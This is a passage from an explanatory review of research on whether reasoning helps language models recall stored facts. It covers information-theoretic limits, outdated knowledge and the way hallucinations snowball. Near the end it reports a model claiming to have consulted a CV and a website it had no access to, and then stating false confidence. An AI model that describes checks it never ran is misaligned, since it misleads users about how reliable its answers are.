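Luck doesn't explain the results for reasoning models, because thinking made them correct more consistently. More varied answers might turn zero correct responses out of eight into two, but they wouldn't turn three into eight. It is harder to rule out that the models inferred the answers. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but less than 20% of those it hadn't, as expected if thinking improves access to stored facts. But a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related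 facts it would need to infer it, so inference could produce the same gap. Better access is the simpler explanation, since the questions are single-hop and need no deduction.

Results differed for ordinary models that the researchers only prompted to think step by step. In Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, this prompting made it more likely that at least one response was correct, but less likely that nearly all responses were correct. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to reason, but the model families also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

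This helps reconcile the findings with those of Sprague and colleagues, who found almost no gain on factual questions. They tested chain-of-thought prompting, and their main source of academic questions, MMLU, is multiple-choice. A model that can see the correct answer among four options has much less need to recall it.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Thinking helped most with the facts that models were worst at recalling directly. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

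Researchers had often attributed poor performance on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. That still seems right for small models, where the difference in encoding was much larger. For the strongest models, limited capacity accounts for only a small part of the problem, at least on Wikipedia facts.

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were easier than those in the original order for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four.

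Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish that. If the options include Love and Money, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which requires the fact only in its original direction.

Reasoning models appear to use the same workaround when they have no options to choose from. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on descriptions of 120 invented celebrities. For the people in the test, the training text always gave the name before the description, while the questions gave the description and asked for the name. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered none of these questions correctly, even with 16 attempts at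 each. The researchers then used example traces and reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason about what it had stored, and it got some of the questions right.

In one successful reasoning trace, the model has to identify a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It recalls more than a dozen people, including an architect and a hoverboard racer, and rejects each one whose description doesn't fit. Every check goes from name to description, the direction the model learned in training, so it never has to recall a name from a description.

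The method works only if the right name comes up as a candidate, and the model made mistakes when checking candidates. Its accuracy on the first try remained low, far below that of a model with all the descriptions in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues had also made the search easier by training the model to produce names from the list at random. Listing candidates is feasible with 120 celebrities or the kings of Nepal, but much less so when the answer could be anyone who has ever lived.

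### Training models to recall

Reasoning models learn to reason mostly on mathematics and code, so they may not have learned the best way to search their own memory. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found some evidence for this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B correctly answered 45.2% of questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA when they prevented it from reasoning, and 60.1% when it reasoned as usual. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2%. Across four models and two sets of factual questions, the instruction added 0.8 points on average. On math problems, it slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models. The effect on recall is small, but the models could evidently recall more than they did with their default reasoning.

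They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. A response earned full reward if it matched the correct answer exactly and half if it contained the answer among other words, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the reasoning trace. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose on datasets the model hadn't trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from 25.5% to 27.6% on the multi-hop HotpotQA. On the much harder SimpleQA, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant.

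The new traces were slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94 on TriviaQA, but they didn't look much better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model had considered Rabindranath Tagore before training and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". After training, its whole trace was the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling. When asked where a Mexican dam is, the trained model named Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before settling on Mexico.

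The model may have learned to reason better or just to recall better, which Ma and Hewitt see as two ends of a spectrum. They didn't test reinforcement learning without reasoning, but Yang, Zang and colleagues did in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer immediately, rewarding only correct answers, and removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training set. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. Chain-of-thought prompting without this training gave smaller and less consistent gains.

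Some of the gain in Ma and Hewitt's experiment could therefore have come from the training method and not from better reasoning. The training also seems to have worked by making stored answers more likely, since the untrained models in Yang and colleagues' study could usually reach the same answers within 256 tries. SimpleQA was again the exception, with no meaningful progress. The models started with only about 4% to 5% of answers correct, which gave the training very few correct answers to reward.

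### Reachable answers and first answers

Much of the evidence that reasoning helps a model recall stored facts relies on pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A user normally sees only one answer. Even with reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single answers to SimpleQA-Verified were right only about 28% of the time, so its pass@100 is a poor guide to how often a user would get a correct answer by asking once.

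Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this gap in 16 open-weight models by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model finish it. On answers longer than one token, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of these corrections may be good guesses, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might think of Paris. But for 77% of the errors that the hint corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, the model also got the right answer without the hint in at least one of 16 sampled chains of thought.

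Choosing the right sample from the 16 is difficult because it requires someone who already knows the answer. In the Gemma 3 models, a single chain of thought did much worse than the hint. Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it was most confident in. This gained little, because although the candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, the model was usually more confident in a wrong one.

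The choice of facts also limits the results. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train on it, and they kept only facts that were stable and had a single clear answer. Their finding that models have encoded 95% to 98% of these facts can't be extended to facts in general.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected facts from web pages that standard quality filters would remove from training data. Their 1,094 questions each have more than one documented answer, such as August 26 and August 27, 1910, for Mother Teresa's date of birth. The three strongest of 32 models gave at least one documented answer and no wrong one about 97% of the time or more. But no model gave every documented answer on more than 52.4% of the questions. Reasoning improved recall but did not close the gap between giving one documented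 answer and giving them all. The facts were public, since Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative websites supported each answer. Neither benchmark covers private records or this week's news.

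## Why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but if the fact is in neither the weights nor the prompt, the model can only guess. Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this intuition in a paper first released in September 2025 and later revised. They also tested 14 reasoning models and found that most gained little accuracy on factual questions from longer reasoning, which the theorem could explain. The proof is sound, but it is less clear which real questions the theorem applies to.

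### Measuring information in bits

The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and one bit halves a list of equally likely possibilities. If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A model that can narrow the list to about 31 has 5 bits of information about the answer.

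Mutual information is an average, so two models with the same 5 bits can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to half the questions and learned nothing about the others. It has about 10 bits on each question it memorized and none on the rest, which averages 5. This model gets about half the questions right, while a model that always narrows the list to 31 candidates and then guesses gets only about 3% right.

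### From the true answer to the output

Zhao and colleagues begin with arbitrary facts, a concept they take from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A question about an arbitrary fact has a fixed list of equally likely answers, and knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help identify the right one. Birthdays nearly fit this definition, since memorizing a thousand of them doesn't make someone better at guessing a stranger's.

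The path from the fact to the model's answer has four stages:

1. The world determines the correct answer, $A$.
2. Training produces a model, $\hat{p}$, whose weights may contain some information about $A$.
3. A program or user prompts the model one or more times, and each prompt can depend on earlier responses. The prompts and responses together form the transcript, $T$.
4. The program computes a final output, $\hat{R}$, from the transcript.

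This covers a single long chain of thought, a vote among many chains, and a model that checks its own work. The program can even use the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. It can't retrain the model or get information from anywhere else.

$$A \longrightarrow \hat{p} \longrightarrow T \longrightarrow \hat{R}$$

In this chain, the true answer affects each stage only through the stage before it. If a stranger's birth certificate had a different date on it, a model trained without any trace of that certificate would still write exactly the same text. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then applies. With $c$ for the original question and $I$ for mutual information, it gives

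$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;T\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

The transcript contains no more information about the answer than the model does, and the output contains no more than the transcript. A longer chain of thought can extract more of what is in the weights, but it can't give the output more information about the answer than the model contains.

### From information to errors

Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this limit into a minimum error rate. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, and $I_{\hat{p}}$ is short for the information in the model, $I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$, then

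$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;1-\frac{I_{\hat{p}}+\log 2}{\log m}$$

Measured in bits, log 2 is 1, and with 1,000 candidates log m is about 10. A model with 1 bit of information must therefore be wrong at least 1 − (1 + 1)/10 = 80% of the time. With 5 bits, the minimum error rate is 1 − (5 + 1)/10 = 40%.

The last column of this table gives the error rate of a model that has memorized some of the answers and guesses the rest at random:

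| Equally likely answers | Information in the model | Minimum error from the bound | Error when memorizing and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 bits | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5 bits | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 bits | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0 bits | 0% | 50% |

The bound is loose because the proof replaces one term, the uncertainty about whether the output is correct, with its largest possible value of 1 bit. This loosens the bound by about 10 percentage points when there are 1,000 candidates and makes it useless when there are only two. The data-processing inequality gives a stricter limit in the two-candidate case. If the weights contain no information about the answer, the output can't either, so accuracy on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions will average 50% however long the model reasons.

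Abstentions count as errors in this bound, so a model can reach the minimum without giving any false answers. Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum for false answers alone by subtracting the highest possible accuracy from the share of questions the model answers. With 1,000 candidates and 1 bit of information, accuracy can't exceed 20%. A model that answers 90% of such questions will therefore answer at least 70% of all the questions falsely. If it answers 10%, the subtraction gives a negative number, so the formula sets no minimum. The theorem doesn't predict how often a model will answer.

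### When facts are not arbitrary

The data-processing inequality holds for every kind of fact. To conclude that a model has no information about a fact missing from its training data, one must also assume that facts are arbitrary. If facts are related, a model may be able to infer one it has never seen.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair that isn't in its training data. Most facts that people ask about fall somewhere between systematic facts like this one and arbitrary ones like a person's birthday.

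One example comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 in 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked models which province certain old addresses are in now. MiniMax-M3 never gave the new province unless the question mentioned the reorganization. With that mention, it was right 43% of the time, probably because it guessed which neighbor the old province had merged with.

Calderon and colleagues rarely found this kind of inference, but they had deliberately chosen facts that were hard to guess, so it is probably more common with everyday questions.

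Candidate answers are also rarely equally likely. Zhao and colleagues handle this by replacing the first term of the bound with the entropy of the answer, $H(A\mid c)$, which measures how uncertain it is before anyone consults the model:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\frac{H(A\mid c)-I_{\hat{p}}-\log 2}{\log m}$$

If 90% of restaurants are open tonight, the entropy of whether a given restaurant is open is only about 0.47 bits, so the right-hand side is negative and the bound is trivial. A model that always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

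The bound also can't be used to measure how much a particular model has stored, because nobody can determine $I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$ from the weights. The strongest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested. A wrong answer after long reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing, since the model may have stored it but failed to recall it.

### Compute-limited and information-limited questions

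Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information to answer it but doesn't fully use that information. More reasoning can help with such a question. A question is information-limited if the model has too little information to answer it, so more reasoning alone is not enough.

Multiplying two large numbers is a clear compute-limited case because the prompt contains all the necessary information and the model only has to calculate. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought prompting helps most with mathematics and logic. But a model can have all the information it needs and still fail. An encrypted message may fully determine the original text yet be impossible to decrypt with any feasible amount of computation, which is why Kalai and colleagues list computational hardness as a separate cause of errors.

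Many questions have both a factual part and a reasoning part. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as $A=f(c,K)$, where $K$ is the background knowledge and $f$ is the reasoning that turns it into an answer. In the earlier question about the architect of the Sydney Opera House, $K$ is the name and the dates, and $f$ is the comparison of two years. If a model never stored the year of Utzon's death, the question is information-limited for that model, however easy the comparison is.

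Retrieval changes the category. If the model can consult an outside source $O$, the chain becomes

$$A \longrightarrow (\hat{p},O) \longrightarrow T \longrightarrow \hat{R}$$

and the limit is now the information in the model and the source together. More reasoning can then pay off again, as it did for GPT-5 mini when Zhao and colleagues gave it a search tool.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact it needed. Questions about events that happened after training are the cleanest test, because the model's weights can't contain reports of those events.

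### Facts newer than the training data

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, often many months before people use the model. The study *Re-Search* (November 2026) lists the cutoffs of the six models it compared, which range from June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B to August 2025 for GPT-5.4. Even the most recent cutoff was 15 months before the study.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's knowledge cutoff from its answers to 1,713 questions about news events from the previous five years. The estimate is the date at which the model's accuracy changes sharply. Each question had to be one that no one could have answered accurately before the news came out. A program had proposed thousands more, and the researchers discarded those about regularly scheduled events because a model could answer them without having seen any report. Some of the remaining questions can still be guessed to some degree.

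A model also doesn't know what day it is unless the prompt includes the date, and even then it may only partly take the date into account. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was more likely to be in the past tense than in the present or future. Averaged over 13 models, the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely fell within about 10 months of the training cutoff. When the researchers stated a different current year in the prompt, models repeated that year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to match it only 1.7% of the time.

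This may be one reason models give outdated answers to questions about the "latest" or "current" holder of something. The researchers did not test this directly, and they used fairly small open models.

### Facts that have changed

With a changed fact, the model does have an answer, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose someone asks in which country the footballer Bernardo Silva plays his club football. A model trained before his 2026 move from Manchester City to Real Madrid might reason like this:

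1. Silva plays for Manchester City.
2. Manchester City plays in England.
3. So Silva plays in England.

The inference is valid and the second step is true, but the answer is wrong because Silva now plays in Spain. Checking the logic won't uncover the mistake. Recalling more about Silva probably won't either, because the model's other information about his recent career also involves Manchester City.

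Researchers have measured this problem since at least 2023, when Vu, Iyyer and colleagues published *FreshLLMs* (2023) and its benchmark, FreshQA. GPT-4, whose stated cutoff was in 2021, answered 69.0% of the questions whose answers never change but only 14.4% of those whose answers typically change within a year. Google's PaLM shows what chain-of-thought prompting added:

| Prompt for PaLM 540B | Questions about knowledge from before 2022 | Questions about knowledge from 2022 on |
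|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.8% | 4.7% |
| Examples with answers only | 56.7% | 8.1% |
| Examples with chains of thought | 64.5% | 6.4% |

Most of the improvement on older knowledge came from including examples, and adding chains of thought to them contributed another 7.8 points. On newer knowledge, examples with chains of thought did slightly worse than examples with only answers. These figures use lenient grading, which is based only on the main answer.

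A few correct answers about recent events don't mean that a model has recent information. Vu and colleagues give the example of the Emmy for best drama series. "Succession" was the most recent winner when they wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly with an outdated fact.

More recent models still have the same problem. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts, such as club transfers, deaths, company revenues and drug labels, that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%), compared with more than 91% with search. Some of the 24 may be good estimates, since the researchers consider changes such as quarterly earnings partly predictable.

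Walters and colleagues also asked models whether a claim containing either the old value or the new one was accurate. Without search, accuracy was between 45.7% and 58.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning made hardly any difference; Gemma 4 31B scored 47.6% with it and 45.7% without. If a model had applied its outdated facts consistently, it would have accepted every old claim, rejected every new one and scored zero. Scores near 50% suggest the models were often guessing, or were accepting both versions.

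In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models at high reasoning effort on questions about fast-changing subjects. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 11.8% for Qwen3-8B to 48.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score doesn't contradict the theorem, because the questions came from existing benchmarks and some of the answers were probably in its training data.

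Benchmarks go out of date too. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers by hand and found that 86% of the errors in them came from changes in the world or in the web pages cited as evidence.

### Outdated answers when the new fact is stored

A model can give an outdated answer even when it has the new fact. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of outdated answer. Suppose a hypothetical team's coach was Ann until 2020, Ben when a model's training data ended in 2022, and is Cara today. A model with no newer information would be expected to answer "Ben". Answering "Ann" is a different failure, because Ann left before the cutoff.

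The Vietnamese reform provides unusually good evidence because it changed thousands of facts on one known date and left others alone. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models that lacked information about the reform. For wards (the smallest local units) that had changed and whose province had merged, the models gave the correct new answer 0% to 1% of the time and a pre-reform answer 88% to 95% of the time. For wards the reform hadn't affected, they were right 73% to 91% of the time. When the researchers added a passage describing the new arrangement to the prompt, the same models answered 71% to 98% of a broader set of questions correctly, so their main problem was the missing information.

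A missing fact was not the main problem for some larger models. Of 67 models, at least 20 could name the new province when the question mentioned the reform, so they had stored the change. Yet when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Adding "as of" and a recent month alone brought six of the 20 to 100%.

Reasoning did not remove this tendency. With reasoning, the share of plain questions for which Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province fell from 51% to 9%, though in many of the other cases the model named both provinces, with the old one first.

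These cases fall between the two categories. The questions aren't information-limited, because the information is in the weights, but extra reasoning does less to bring it out than a few words about the date. Some of the old answers may also reflect reasonable readings of the question. For example, a user who gives an address in an abolished district may want the old province.

Medicine has a similar problem, since old and new advice can both be in the training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answer has changed. Llama 3.3 had the largest margin in favor of the new answers, but it scored only 7.4 points higher when graded against them than against the old ones.

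### Private and local facts

Kalai and Vempala illustrate an arbitrary fact with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can write such a sentence, but it cannot know whether the sentence is true unless someone recorded the lunch and the record reached the training data. The same applies to a patient's latest test results or the contents of a company's internal files. There is little benchmark evidence on facts like these, partly because publishing the questions and answers would make them public. The argument here therefore rests mostly on the theorem, and there is little dispute that it applies when a fact has left no trace in the training data.

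Local facts are often public but appear in very few places. Vietnam's provincial mergers were national news, but a particular ward's new name might appear only in an official table. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all correctly identified what had become of every merged province that took a new name. When asked for the new names of wards in questions that mentioned the reform, they were right only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively. Phan and Nguyen treat these as minimum figures because reasoning models sometimes returned an empty answer.

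The gap was wider for several other models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. They named the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards tested, but the new ward for at most 4%. The name an official chose for a particular ward can't be deduced from the fact that a reform happened.

### Facts too rare to learn

Some facts are old, stable and public but so rarely mentioned that a model never learns them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, in January, June and July, but the correct date is in the autumn.

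"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often models should get facts such as birthdays wrong, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears only once. If someone collected more text of the same kind, about 20% of the new birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training set at all. A model that has learned to produce similar text will state birthdays for such people too, and nearly all of those will be wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many are missing, and the model may well get those right.

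The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often its statements are true. For birthdays, $E$ is 364. With a billion training examples and $s$ at 20%, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so a well-calibrated model will be wrong at least 19% of the time.

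This bound applies to a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. That later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. A model that abstains avoids giving a false answer, but it still can't tell the user the birthday.

The result also does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make up references. The facts at risk are more obscure, such as a detail in the notes of a public meeting that no other document mentions.

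## How a false step becomes a confident wrong answer

When a model lacks a fact it needs partway through a reasoning trace, it often generates a plausible claim instead of stopping there. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the trace builds on that claim. The resulting wrong answer can look better supported than a bare guess.

### One error, step by step

Take the question of whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House was alive when it opened, and suppose that a small model never stored the year of Jørn Utzon's death. Its trace might go like this:

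1. The architect was Jørn Utzon, which is true.
2. The model writes "Utzon died in". Text that begins this way usually continues with a year, so years get most of the probability even though the model has no good reason to prefer one over another. The software picks 1968.
3. The model recalls that Utzon never saw the finished building. This is also true, and it seems to fit the date.
4. The Opera House opened in 1973, which is after 1968.
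5. The model concludes that Utzon was not alive, having died five years before the opening.

Only the date in the second step is false, and it is worded the same way as the dates the model really recalled. The true fact in the third step makes the error more convincing because it seems to confirm the false date.

People often estimate this risk by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. If a chain has three steps and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time. The calculation illustrates why long chains are fragile, but real steps aren't independent.

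Steps about an obscure subject tend to fail together. Suppose a model gets every step right on half its three-step questions and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it now gets all three steps right about 76% of the time, slightly more often than if its mistakes were spread evenly across questions. All the mistakes fall on the harder questions.

An early mistake also changes what comes after it. If the model names the wrong architect, it can give that person's dates correctly and still answer wrongly. But a model sometimes corrects a mistake, or reaches the right answer despite a false step. The multiplication leaves out both effects.

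Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied how one mistake leads to others. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Nearly all the claims in this check were false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well, and the percentages may overstate the models' ability to tell false claims from true ones.

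The models in this experiment usually answered yes or no first and justified the answer afterward. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the errors sharply, and eliminated them on questions about US senators. But in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim.

Newer models avoid some of this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple steps, in which they looked up values in a dictionary and kept a running sum. It found that errors in a model's earlier output made further errors more likely. According to the summary of these results in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), bigger models had the same problem, but letting a model think removed it. In a task like this, the model can redo the lookup and the sum, but it can't look up a date it never stored.

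### False facts in reasoning traces

The related facts that a model writes in its trace can help it recall an answer, but some of those facts are false. In a large-scale audit, Gekhman and colleagues took the lists of facts they had extracted from Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces, with 100 traces per question, and had the same model check each fact separately, this time with web search. The lists left out statements of the answer itself, so a wrong answer was not counted as a false fact. The researchers discarded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute.

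On SimpleQA-Verified, traces with only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. The gap was wider on EntityQuestions, where the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of the gap must come from the questions themselves, since obscure questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces containing a false fact with clean traces for the same question. They fitted a line predicting a question's success rate in the traces with a false fact from its success rate in the clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be close to 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, so a much smaller gap remained.

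Some of what remains could be a statistical artifact. A question needed only 10 traces of each kind to enter the comparison, and random error in the clean-trace rates flattens a fitted line even when both kinds of trace do equally well.

Even a real gap within questions would only be a correlation. In some samples the model's recall may go badly, producing both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other. A more direct test would be to insert a false fact into a clean trace and see whether the answer changes. The checker also had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some true but obscure facts may count as false, although the researchers checked 20 labels by hand and found no mistakes.

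### Errors about facts the model has stored

A model can take a false step even when it knows the fact it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a benchmark that tests whether models use facts they can recall. Each of its 2,925 questions about scientists gives two names and a short biography that fits both people, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. In a simple illustration, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the biography says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Two separate questions test whether the model knows the deciding fact about each candidate.

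| Model | Thinking | Chose the wrong scientist | Share of these errors where the model got both separate questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78.1% |
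| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 80.4% |

In most rows, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in at least half of its errors. It had missed both in at most 5.5% of its errors. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 only a little, and Gemini not at all. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have inflated its scores.

When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings had no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. This could mean that the models knew the facts but failed to apply them, or that their recall was unreliable, the same weakness seen in studies of the compositionality gap.

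Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute the errors to associations so common in training data that they outweigh the deciding fact. A preference for the more famous scientist does not explain the errors, because the models made fewer of them on the 61% of questions where the wrong candidate was more famous. The researchers suggest that more specific associations are responsible, such as those between a person and an award, but they could not measure these in the models' training data.

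Similar errors occur on questions that don't require obscure facts. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Error rates on 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem inside reasoning traces. They ran two small Qwen3 models, each with 4 billion parameters, on 2,500 problems from a mathematics training set. When a model's final answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned it into a separate question and asked that small model. The researchers call the error context-sensitive if the small model answered correctly.

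Context-sensitive errors made up nearly 70% of the failures, while missing knowledge accounted for few of them. The share of context-sensitive errors depends on which model judges the failures. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was 68% with the original judge and 59% with GPT-OSS-120B.

In a second experiment, the researchers added irrelevant conditions to math problems without changing the solution. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and the accuracy of the version trained to think fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. Surrounding text can therefore cause mistakes that the model wouldn't otherwise make. The 70% figure shouldn't be extended to questions about people and places, though, because small models probably lack far more facts about them than rules of arithmetic.

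### Support for an early guess

A model can also invent evidence for a guess it already made. Zhao and colleagues describe a question about the year AAAI, an association for AI research, recognized a particular researcher. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went through a few possibilities and answered that it didn't know. With high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", mentioned checking the man's CV and the list of fellows on AAAI's website, and ended up "fairly sure it's 2005". The year was wrong, and the model had no access to the CV or the website.

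In the traces that Gekhman and colleagues studied, models also commonly planned searches they could not run. Such a plan is harmless in itself, but a model may reason in later steps as though it had done the search.

Zhao and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, after people's tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. They also measured where in the trace the wrong final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%.

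Despite these percentages, the model can guess after more tokens at high effort, because high-effort traces are much longer. If a trace grows from 100 tokens to 800, for example, the guess moves from about the 46th token to about the 138th, while the text after it grows from 54 tokens to more than 600. In the plotted examples, the wrong answer also recurred more often in longer traces. This is consistent with confirmation bias, although repetition alone doesn't show that the extra text made the model more confident.

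### Learning from false steps

Training can make a model more likely to repeat a false step. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it also reinforces any false facts in a response that ends correctly. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn false facts this way. They illustrate the problem with a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts this, and correctly names Everest in its answer.

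Researchers trained six open models on two sets of factual questions, one from TriviaQA and one about articles and short books. Roughly 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning traces contained false facts. The researchers took false facts from responses with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact as one of the options. They asked the models these questions at several points during training. After a response containing a false fact had earned a reward, the models chose that fact 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points.

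On TriviaQA, models memorized false facts they had retracted about as strongly as those they had left uncorrected. Backtracking helps in mathematics because it can stop a mistake from reaching the answer. It may do the same for factual questions, but the reward still applies to the mistaken sentence.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions, perhaps because of how training scores the responses. With the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, if only one of 16 responses is correct, it scores about +3.9, but if 12 are correct, each scores about +0.6. A false fact in the only correct response to a hard question is therefore reinforced much more strongly.

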